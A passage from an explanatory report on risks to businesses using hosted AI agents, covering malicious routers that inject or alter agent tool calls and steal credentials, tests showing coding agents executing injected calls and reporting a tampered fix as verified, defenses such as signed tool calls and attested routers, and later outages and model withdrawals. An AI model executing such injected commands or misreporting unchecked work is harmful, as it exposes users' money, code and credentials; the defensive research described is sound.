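|---|---|---|
| The router put an attacker's command or package into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Somebody used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. The credential count is a minimum, because a router that copied a credential without using it would have gone undetected. Two of the nine tampering routers altered tool calls only under certain conditions, so a short trial can't establish that a router is safe.

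The study covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues didn't test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or services for large companies, so their overall rate of about 2% doesn't estimate the chance that a mainstream router is malicious. Even for paid routers in these markets, finding one malicious router among 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The study does establish that some operators tamper with tool calls, and mainstream operators have the same technical ability.

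In November, Wu and colleagues found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 responses from 20 other routers. They sent separate, harmless questions about code and software setup, so an operator who targets working agents may have had no reason to tamper with the responses. Even if the test would have exposed every tampering router, finding none in 20 is compatible with up to about 14% of routers tampering. Four of the routers returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, though none did so in a second round of tests. Five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) than the official API did for the same request. They may have added their own text or inflated the count.

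Liu and colleagues also set up relays with deliberately weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, these drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people then used them in routes serving working agents. About 2 billion tokens passed through the relays, along with 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Whoever controlled the relays could have inserted commands in all 440 sessions, and in 401 of them the agent ran commands without asking its user. These users had probably never heard of the relays, and connecting to an honest router wouldn't have protected them if that router, or a supplier further along, bought access through one of the relays.

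### Altered code that passes its tests

To measure what tampering could do to software, Luo and colleagues set up their own relay and had agents fix real bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The relay replaced part of the model's fix with code that contained a security flaw. Public tests, which a developer would see, checked whether the bug was gone, and a hidden test checked for the flaw.

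Over 60 runs with five models, the code failed the hidden security test 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% in honest runs. It passed the public tests 51.7% of the time, compared with about 60% in honest runs, so a developer who relied on those tests would have noticed little. Some runs failed both the hidden and public tests, and the totals imply that between 20.7% and 51.7% of runs passed the public tests but failed the hidden one. In a second experiment on shorter programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

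In a demonstration with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the relay changed one line, which removed a protection against malicious content on web pages. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

Filters that look for suspicious content did poorly. The best one caught 30% of the altered code on the programming problems, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. This is unsurprising, since the altered code was valid and plausible, and its only distinguishing feature was that the model hadn't written it. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from changing an agent's plan, also offered limited protection, because it assumes that the program it executes came from its planner. On AgentDojo, attacks against CaMeL succeeded 14.5% of the time at first and 50.1% of the time once the relay targeted that program.

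### Checks on the customer's side

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether the safeguards in coding agents stop tampering. They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three software tasks and inserted one of 400 prepared malicious tool calls into each run. With their built-in settings, the agents blocked none of these calls.

Failures also occurred in modes that should have been safer. In planning mode, Claude Code instructs the model not to change anything, but the inserted call didn't come from the model. In other modes a second model reviews actions, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. Users' tasks mostly still succeeded, with completion rates falling by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

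Three tasks are too few to give a reliable rate for other work, and Fu and colleagues wrote the malicious calls themselves. The complete failure is still informative, because none of the agents checked where a tool call came from.

A list of approved web domains and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. Reviewing models that the agent reached directly, not through the router, blocked 39% to 64%, but 9% to 53% of what they blocked was harmless. The list did better in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it stopped every injected command and package with 1% false alarms. Those attacks all used unapproved domains or packages, and an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time. A list of domains also can't catch an edit that only adds a bug.

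The wholesaler's payments are easier to protect than software. The firm can look up account numbers in its own records and check amounts against its orders, and these checks protect against a dishonest router as well as a forged invoice.

### Signing what the agent will execute

The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, called sign-c, lets the agent's software check that a tool call came from the provider. The customer installs a small verifier next to the agent. It contains the provider's public key and a rule that this provider signs every reply. Both must arrive by a route the router doesn't control, such as a direct download from the provider or a signed installer. A payment request then goes through these steps:

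1. The verifier signs the agent's request and sends it through the router.
2. The provider checks that signature, and the model writes its reply.
3. Signing software at the provider picks out the tool calls, with their names, arguments and order, and the stated reason the reply ended. It puts them into a standard form, written κ(c), in which spacing and the order of fields make no difference.
4. It signs a short record, b = (session, turn, H(κ(request)), H(κ(c))), where H is a hash.
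5. The router forwards the reply and may reformat it.
6. The verifier builds the same record from its own request and the tool calls that arrived. It passes the reply to the agent only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

If the router has changed the account number, the last hash differs and the verifier rejects the call before any money moves. The session and turn numbers stop the router from replaying an earlier genuine payment. The request hash stops the router from changing the request and returning the model's real answer to the changed version.

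A missing signature also counts as failure, because otherwise the router could delete the signature and send any response. The router can still stop forwarding responses, but the customer would notice that.

Honest routers often reformat replies, which can invalidate a signature over the whole reply. When Luo and colleagues extended the signature to the surrounding text or the exact bytes, the verifier began to reject honest replies. When they signed only the executable part, it rejected every altered reply and none of 694 honest ones. The extra work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically needed.

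The tests produced no false rejections in 694 replies, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 230, which would be a nuisance for a firm whose agents make thousands of calls a day. The tests covered only changes in spacing and field order. Many routers convert replies from one provider's format to another's, or pass them on piece by piece as the model generates them, and Luo and colleagues didn't test either case.

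The signature doesn't cover the ordinary text, so a router could still rewrite the summary that a clerk reads before approving a payment. And like any signature, it doesn't show that the signed payment is correct.

### Email signatures, direct connections and sealed routers

Sign-c borrows its main idea from DKIM, a standard for email. The sender's mail system signs the body and selected headers of a message, and the recipient's system looks up the sender's public key and checks the signature. Mail servers along the way can read and forward the message but can't change the signed parts unnoticed. DKIM tolerates small formatting changes, but Luo and colleagues argue that its rules wouldn't tolerate the changes routers make to tool calls. DKIM alone also doesn't require the recipient to reject an unsigned message, whereas sign-c's verifier is set in advance to require a signature.

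Connecting directly to the provider removes the problem, because ordinary encryption then runs from the agent to the provider. The customer loses the convenience of a router and needs a separate account with each provider. That seems a small drawback for an invoice-paying agent that uses one or two models.

A third approach puts the part of the router that handles messages inside attested hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such router, AEGIS. Before sending anything, software running alongside the agent checks that a genuine chip is running the expected code. That code forwards every message unchanged, and only to a fixed list of providers. The router's operator still manages accounts and billing but sees only encrypted messages. In tests, AEGIS blocked every kind of tampering that Liu and colleagues had described, as well as the copying of secrets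 from messages.

AEGIS needs no help from the provider, which is its main advantage over signatures. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the code. The part that handles messages is only 851 lines long, so a review is feasible. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version, and one coding agent found eight of them while another found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and an attacker may be able to use these to reconstruct some of the text.

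| Approach | Altered tool calls | Secrets in messages | Who has to act | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | No router to alter them | No router to read them | The customer | Loss of the router's services |
| Provider signatures (sign-c) | The verifier rejects them | Protected only with sign-c's optional encryption | The provider and the customer | 2.97 ms per call |
| Attested router (AEGIS) | The operator can't make them | Hidden from the operator, apart from size and timing | The operator and the customer | 5.7 ms per small request, 12 ms per session |

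The delay AEGIS adds grows with the size of the message, reaching 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes. None of these delays matters much when a model takes a second or more to answer. Verification takes longer when the router also decides which model should answer. *VeriRouter* (2026) makes that decision verifiable, but adds 4.08 seconds per turn, or 0.11 seconds if the router keeps the same choice for a whole session.

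### Who signs responses now

No major provider appears to sign tool calls in a form that a customer's agent can check. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026. A September survey, *Beyond Training* (2026), reports that OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls but doesn't sign them, and that Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity without signing each call.

The survey does credit Anthropic with a signing feature. Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces, and its API checks the signature when a customer sends a block back in a later request. The check lets Anthropic detect altered reasoning, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to execute a tool call that has just arrived.

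Some smaller services go further and provide a signature for each response. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes one that covers the model's name, the prompt and the output. Phala's *verify signature* describes a gateway in attested hardware that issues a signed receipt for each response, but warns that ordinary client programs don't check it. A customer of either service needs software that checks the signature and refuses to act if the check fails.

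The low measured overhead suggests that computing power isn't what keeps the major providers from signing responses. They would need to agree on a standard form for tool calls, publish keys and support customers whose routers break the signatures. They may also feel little pressure to do so, since customers who connect directly don't need signatures.

### LiteLLM, an honest router under attack

A router can become dangerous even if its operator is honest. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. The added code searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

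LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. The compromise of Trivy apparently exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Help Net Security blames dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because it has the same name as the intended package. LiteLLM's explanation is more likely because its investigators found signs that somebody had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, though the company called its findings preliminary.

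Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of its components. The company has since rebuilt its release process and begun signing the images.

A LiteLLM gateway is an attractive target even when its software is genuine, because it holds the firm's keys for every provider. In August, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send those keys to a server the user chose. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains that the gateway checked requests against an incomplete list of forbidden settings. The AWS toolkit that ran commands hidden in package names had the same kind of weakness. The LiteLLM flaw was one of eleven that a Python security database added for the gateway on October 1. The database lists none of the eleven as affecting version 1.97.0 or later.

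Attackers are looking for such gateways. *InferD* (2026) describes an imitation LiteLLM gateway that researchers put online to attract them. Three sources sent it 601 requests containing code to collect credentials, including from the services where firms store their cloud secrets. Because the gateway was an imitation, these requests show only that attackers tried to steal credentials.

With provider signatures, agents could have rejected any tool calls that a hijacked gateway altered. With an attested router, the malicious release would have had a different hash, and agents would have refused to connect unless somebody had approved the update. Neither measure would have protected the provider keys, because Sign-c doesn't cover them and AEGIS stores them on the operator's ordinary computer. A firm that runs its own gateway should therefore install only versions it has checked, give the gateway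 separate keys with spending limits, and be able to replace those keys within minutes.

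## Preparing for outages, updates and loss of access to a hosted model

Even with an honest provider and a secure connection, the wholesaler depends on a service that somebody else runs. The model may fail to respond, its answers may change after the provider changes something, or the provider may withdraw it. Each event needs its own preparation, and a precaution against one can cause another. For example, switching to a backup model during an outage keeps payments moving but also changes the answers.

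### How often hosted models fail

Uptime is the share of time during which a service works. A service with 99.5% uptime is down for

0.005 × 720 hours = 3.6 hours

in a 30-day month. Providers publish their own figures on status pages. In the table, the first row comes from the page of Anthropic (2026) as it stood on June 10, the next two from Anthropic (2026) on August 26, and the last two from OpenAI.

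| Service | Period | Uptime | Downtime per 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 6.0 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| Claude chat service | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 4.6 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes |

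The two companies' figures cover different months, so they aren't a fair comparison. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days. OpenAI also averages its figures over all models, customer tiers and types of error, and warns that individual customers' experience may differ. According to IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026), requests to GPT-6 Luna had a raised error rate for 56 minutes that day. The average would understate the effect on a firm that used only Luna.

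The wholesaler should therefore count its own failed requests and use that count to decide when to switch to a backup. Status pages can also fail. On August 14, some users couldn't reach Anthropic's status page for about three hours because of a problem with its security certificate.

Outages are usually short. Anthropic logged incidents on 10 of the 15 days to August 26, many of them limited to one model or product. One of the longer ones, on August 24, lasted 2 hours and 46 minutes. The wholesaler receives 500 invoices a month, or about three per working hour, so an outage of that length delays eight or nine payments, which could probably wait until the next day.

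After an outage, the agent has to pick up any work that was missed or interrupted. During an outage on November 13, Anthropic (2026) warned that scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that some had not run at all. An agent that reads only the last hour's mail would miss the invoices from a skipped run, so it should look for every invoice not yet marked as handled. It may also lose its connection just after sending a payment request and not know whether the payment went through. If each payment has a unique key and the agent uses the same key when it retries, the payment software can recognise the second attempt and avoid paying twice.

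### When two providers fail together

For two providers A and B,

P(both down) = P(A down) × P(B down, given that A is down).

If two hosted models, A and B, each have 99.5% uptime and fail independently, both are down at the same time for about one minute a month. If B is also down for 20% of A's downtime, that rises to about 43 minutes. As with two reviewing models, the benefit of the second depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first.

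A second model from the same provider is often a poor backup. On November 23, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models had raised error rates at the same time. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) puts the duration at 1 hour and 18 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes an April failure that also caused authentication errors. When authentication fails, the API rejects requests before they reach any model, so switching models doesn't help.

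Different providers may also share infrastructure. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within the same few hours (Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026)). SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (also reported in Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026)). Anthropic, which develops Claude, was plausibly one of these partners, because it rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026)).

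Anthropic cited only "an infrastructure issue", and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. Even so, the Memphis failure by itself shows that a problem in one building can interrupt several companies' services. A firm that chose Grok as its backup for Claude might not have known that both could depend on that building.

In an earlier case, on November 18, 2025, Claude's chat service had errors for about three hours, which Anthropic attributed to an outside vendor (IsDown, *Outage in Anthropic*, 2025). The vendor was probably Cloudflare, whose network had a worldwide outage that day that also interrupted ChatGPT.

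Customers often can't check in advance whether two model providers share a supplier. In July 2026, OpenAI said it was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" to fix an outage, but BTW Media reported that it hadn't named the company. A buyer can ask both model providers which data centres and network companies they use, though both may refuse to answer.

The agent's tools can fail separately from its model. For just over 24 hours on November 12 and 13, a fault at Microsoft broke the mail and calendar tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365. If the wholesaler's invoices had arrived in a Microsoft mailbox, switching from Claude to another model wouldn't have restored the agent's access to them.

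### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails closed if it refuses everything while the model is unavailable, and fails open if it lets everything through. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

Suppose the wholesaler uses face recognition at the warehouse door. If the matcher stops responding, the door should stay locked from the outside (fail closed), and people can use a card to enter instead. It must still open by hand from the inside (fail open) in case of fire.

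Deciding how a fraud check should fail is harder, because an attacker can wait for an outage. Suppose the firm that screens 100,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, has a filter that is unavailable 0.54% of the time and fails open. About 540 requests would go through unscreened, and if the malicious requests weren't timed to outages, an average of only about 0.5 of those 540 would be malicious. But status pages are public, so an attacker can hold all 100 malicious requests until the provider announces an outage. A shop that would lose customers by refusing every card could still let small purchases through, up to a fixed total for the whole outage. The wholesaler should fail closed, because its suppliers can wait a few hours.

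A software release should also fail closed in most cases, since the old version keeps running while the new one waits. Urgent security fixes are the exception, because waiting leaves a known vulnerability open. The firm can authorize two named engineers in advance to jointly approve such a release without the model.

Developers can also make this choice by accident. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, a file used by its bot filter grew too large to load. Newer servers returned error pages, while older ones gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules shut out real people. A fraud check that recorded a missing answer as a risk score of zero would do the opposite and approve everything. The enforcement point should treat "no answer" as a separate result with its own rule.

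### Pinned versions and changes nobody announced

The model name in a request may be an alias for the newest release or the name of one exact version. Using the exact name, which developers call pinning, prevents the provider from moving the customer to new weights without notice. Pinning only postpones the change, because providers retire old versions. They usually announce the retirement date weeks or months ahead, and requests for the old version fail after that date. The customer should test the successor while both versions are available.

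A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes in behaviour between versions of a hosted model, though the models it tested are long out of date. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of generated code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The second drop came largely from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. Critics pointed out that a change in behaviour like this isn't necessarily a loss of ability, but code with those marks would still fail in a program that ran the output directly.

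Pinning a model version keeps its weights the same, but the servers that run it can still change. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how three infrastructure faults had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

| Fault | Effect | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix began September 4 |
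| A wrong setting made unlikely text fragments likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest fragment | The same prompt could work once and then fail | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 12 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others, because a user who reached the wrong server tended to be sent back to it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, so two customers using the same model on different platforms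 could have had quite different experiences.

The compiler fault shows how a repair can expose another problem. Anthropic's servers split a model across many chips, then search the combined results for the most likely next tokens. In December 2024, engineers found that rounding differences between steps sometimes made the most likely token disappear, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate search, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

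Anthropic's own tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand. It promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live systems.

A customer could also have missed the first fault in testing. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, 200 independent test requests would have had a 20% chance of all avoiding it. The chance would have been higher for tests run in one session, because requests tended to return to the same server.

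Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem after users complained about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Several users said they had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Complaints are weak evidence of how large a decline is, but in 2025 users had reported real faults before the provider detected them in its own tests.

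### A regression test for a decision model

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. To test a model that makes decisions this way, the firm needs a fixed set of cases with known answers and a limit on how much the results may change.

Suppose the wholesaler's model gives each invoice a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the payment software holds every invoice that scores 0.80 or more. The firm collects 200 known frauds and 2,000 honest invoices. It runs the current version on them twice to learn how many decisions change by chance, then runs the new version on the same cases. It decides beforehand to accept at most four more missed frauds and ten more honest invoices held. The results below are invented and show one such update.

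| Version and threshold | Frauds caught | Honest invoices held | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.80 | 190 of 200 | 20 of 2,000 | 98.6% |
| New, 0.80 | 160 of 200 | 6 of 2,000 | 97.9% |
| New, 0.65 | 190 of 200 | 20 of 2,000 | 98.6% |

With the old threshold of 0.80, overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but missed frauds rose from 10 to 40. A firm that looked only at accuracy might have accepted the update. Here the new version separates frauds from honest invoices as well as the old one did, but it gives both lower scores, so lowering the threshold restores the earlier results.

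The firm should choose the new threshold on one half of the cases and check it on the other, because a threshold chosen and tested on the same cases will look better than it is. It should also add recent frauds to the test regularly, since results on last year's frauds are a poor guide to performance on this year's. Running the full test before each planned update, and a sample of it every day, gives some protection against unannounced changes. A sudden change in the share of invoices held is another useful warning and is easy to monitor.

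### Withdrawn models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

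Customers who reached the model through a router also lost access. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that API calls began returning a "not found" error and that Vercel, which runs a router, suspended the model for all users without knowing whether it would return.

Most customers had no part in the dispute, which was over a way Amazon researchers had found around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the order on June 30, and the models returned the next day, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved it on June 26.

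Uptime figures can leave out such an event entirely. Anthropic's status page showed 99.46% uptime for the API over the 90 days to August 26, which corresponds to less than 12 hours of downtime, although that period included all 19 days of the suspension. The figure stayed high because the API was still working, even though it no longer offered that model.

The service had also changed when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new safety filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The model kept its name, but a firm that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days needed to test it again in July.

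*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a provider keep serving Americans under a similar order, but they wouldn't help a British wholesaler.

Providers also withdraw models for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, which said it had less than five days' notice of the cut. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after protests. In September, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated.

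### A backup model is a different link

A backup model may differ from the main model in the errors it makes and in how well it resists injected instructions, so evidence about the main model doesn't apply to the backup. For example, a cheaper backup will probably be easier for an attacker to steer.

The backup therefore needs its own prompt, threshold and regression test. It also needs regular use, because a backup that nobody has run for six months may fail when the firm needs it. The wholesaler could send the backup a copy of every tenth invoice and compare its decisions with the main model's, without letting it pay anything. During an outage, the payment software could apply a lower cumulative limit.

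An outsider may be able to choose which model reads a document. If a safety filter sends blocked requests to an older model, the sender of an invoice might include text that looks like a cyberattack so that the older model handles it. The agent's log should record which model produced each tool call, and the payment software can hold any payment where the model changed unexpectedly.

A person may be the best backup for a small workload. If Fable 5 had been reading the wholesaler's invoices, staff would have had to process about 317 of them by hand during the June suspension. At five minutes each, that is 26 hours of work over nearly three weeks.

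### Contracts, second providers and open weights

| Precaution | The model doesn't answer | It answers differently | The customer loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | May give a refund or credit afterwards | May require notice of new versions | May require notice, but can't override a government order |
| A second provider | Helps if the failures are independent | Lets the firm switch to a model it has tested | Helps unless the same order or supplier affects both |
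| Open weights on the firm's own machines | Replaces the provider's outages with the firm's | The firm decides when anything changes | No provider can switch the model off |
| A manual procedure | Works for small volumes | Gives the firm something to compare with | Works for small volumes |

Contract terms are the weakest protection against an interruption, because they compensate the firm later but don't keep work such as invoice processing running in the meantime. The compensation is often a credit for a share of the customer's bill, which may be tiny compared with the loss. Notice periods are more valuable, since ninety days' warning that a model will be retired gives the firm time to test a successor. The firm should ask for notice of changes to safety filters and serving software as well as weights.

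Open weights give the firm the most control but leave it responsible for hardware, staff, security updates and any backdoor in the downloaded file. The serving software can still introduce faults like those at Anthropic, but the firm can keep the old version and go back to it. A middle course is to rent an open model from one host and keep a tested arrangement with another. The firm can then change hosts without changing the weights, though it should still run its regression test, since even honest hosts can serve the same model differently.

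These precautions cost money, and few firms need all of them. The wholesaler could probably manage with a hosted model pinned to one version, a clerk and a reasonable notice period. A bank that screens card payments every second can't fall back on clerks, so a second provider or running a model on its own machines would be worth much more to it.

### Financial rules on outside suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It sets rules for managing technology risks, reporting incidents, testing and dealing with outside suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, firms also need a plan for leaving the supplier. The regulators' first annual report attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report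 shows*).

DORA also lets regulators designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)). A designated supplier's lead overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations, and the supplier can face penalties in some circumstances.

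PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for direct oversight under DORA in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. For now, if a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the cloud supplier is under direct oversight but the model's developer is not. The bank must still consider its dependence on that developer, even if they have no contract with each other.

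The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for those suppliers and investigate them. The three UK regulators signed a cooperation agreement with their European counterparts in January 2026. Designating a supplier doesn't relieve its customers of responsibility under either the UK or the EU regime.

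Separate UK rules require banks and many other financial firms to identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and test whether they can stay within those limits. The rules don't cover the wholesaler, which isn't a financial firm, but it could benefit from the same method. If it decides that supplier payments can wait two working days, it can disconnect the model for two days in a quiet month and see whether its staff can find the unpaid invoices, verify the account numbers and pay on time.
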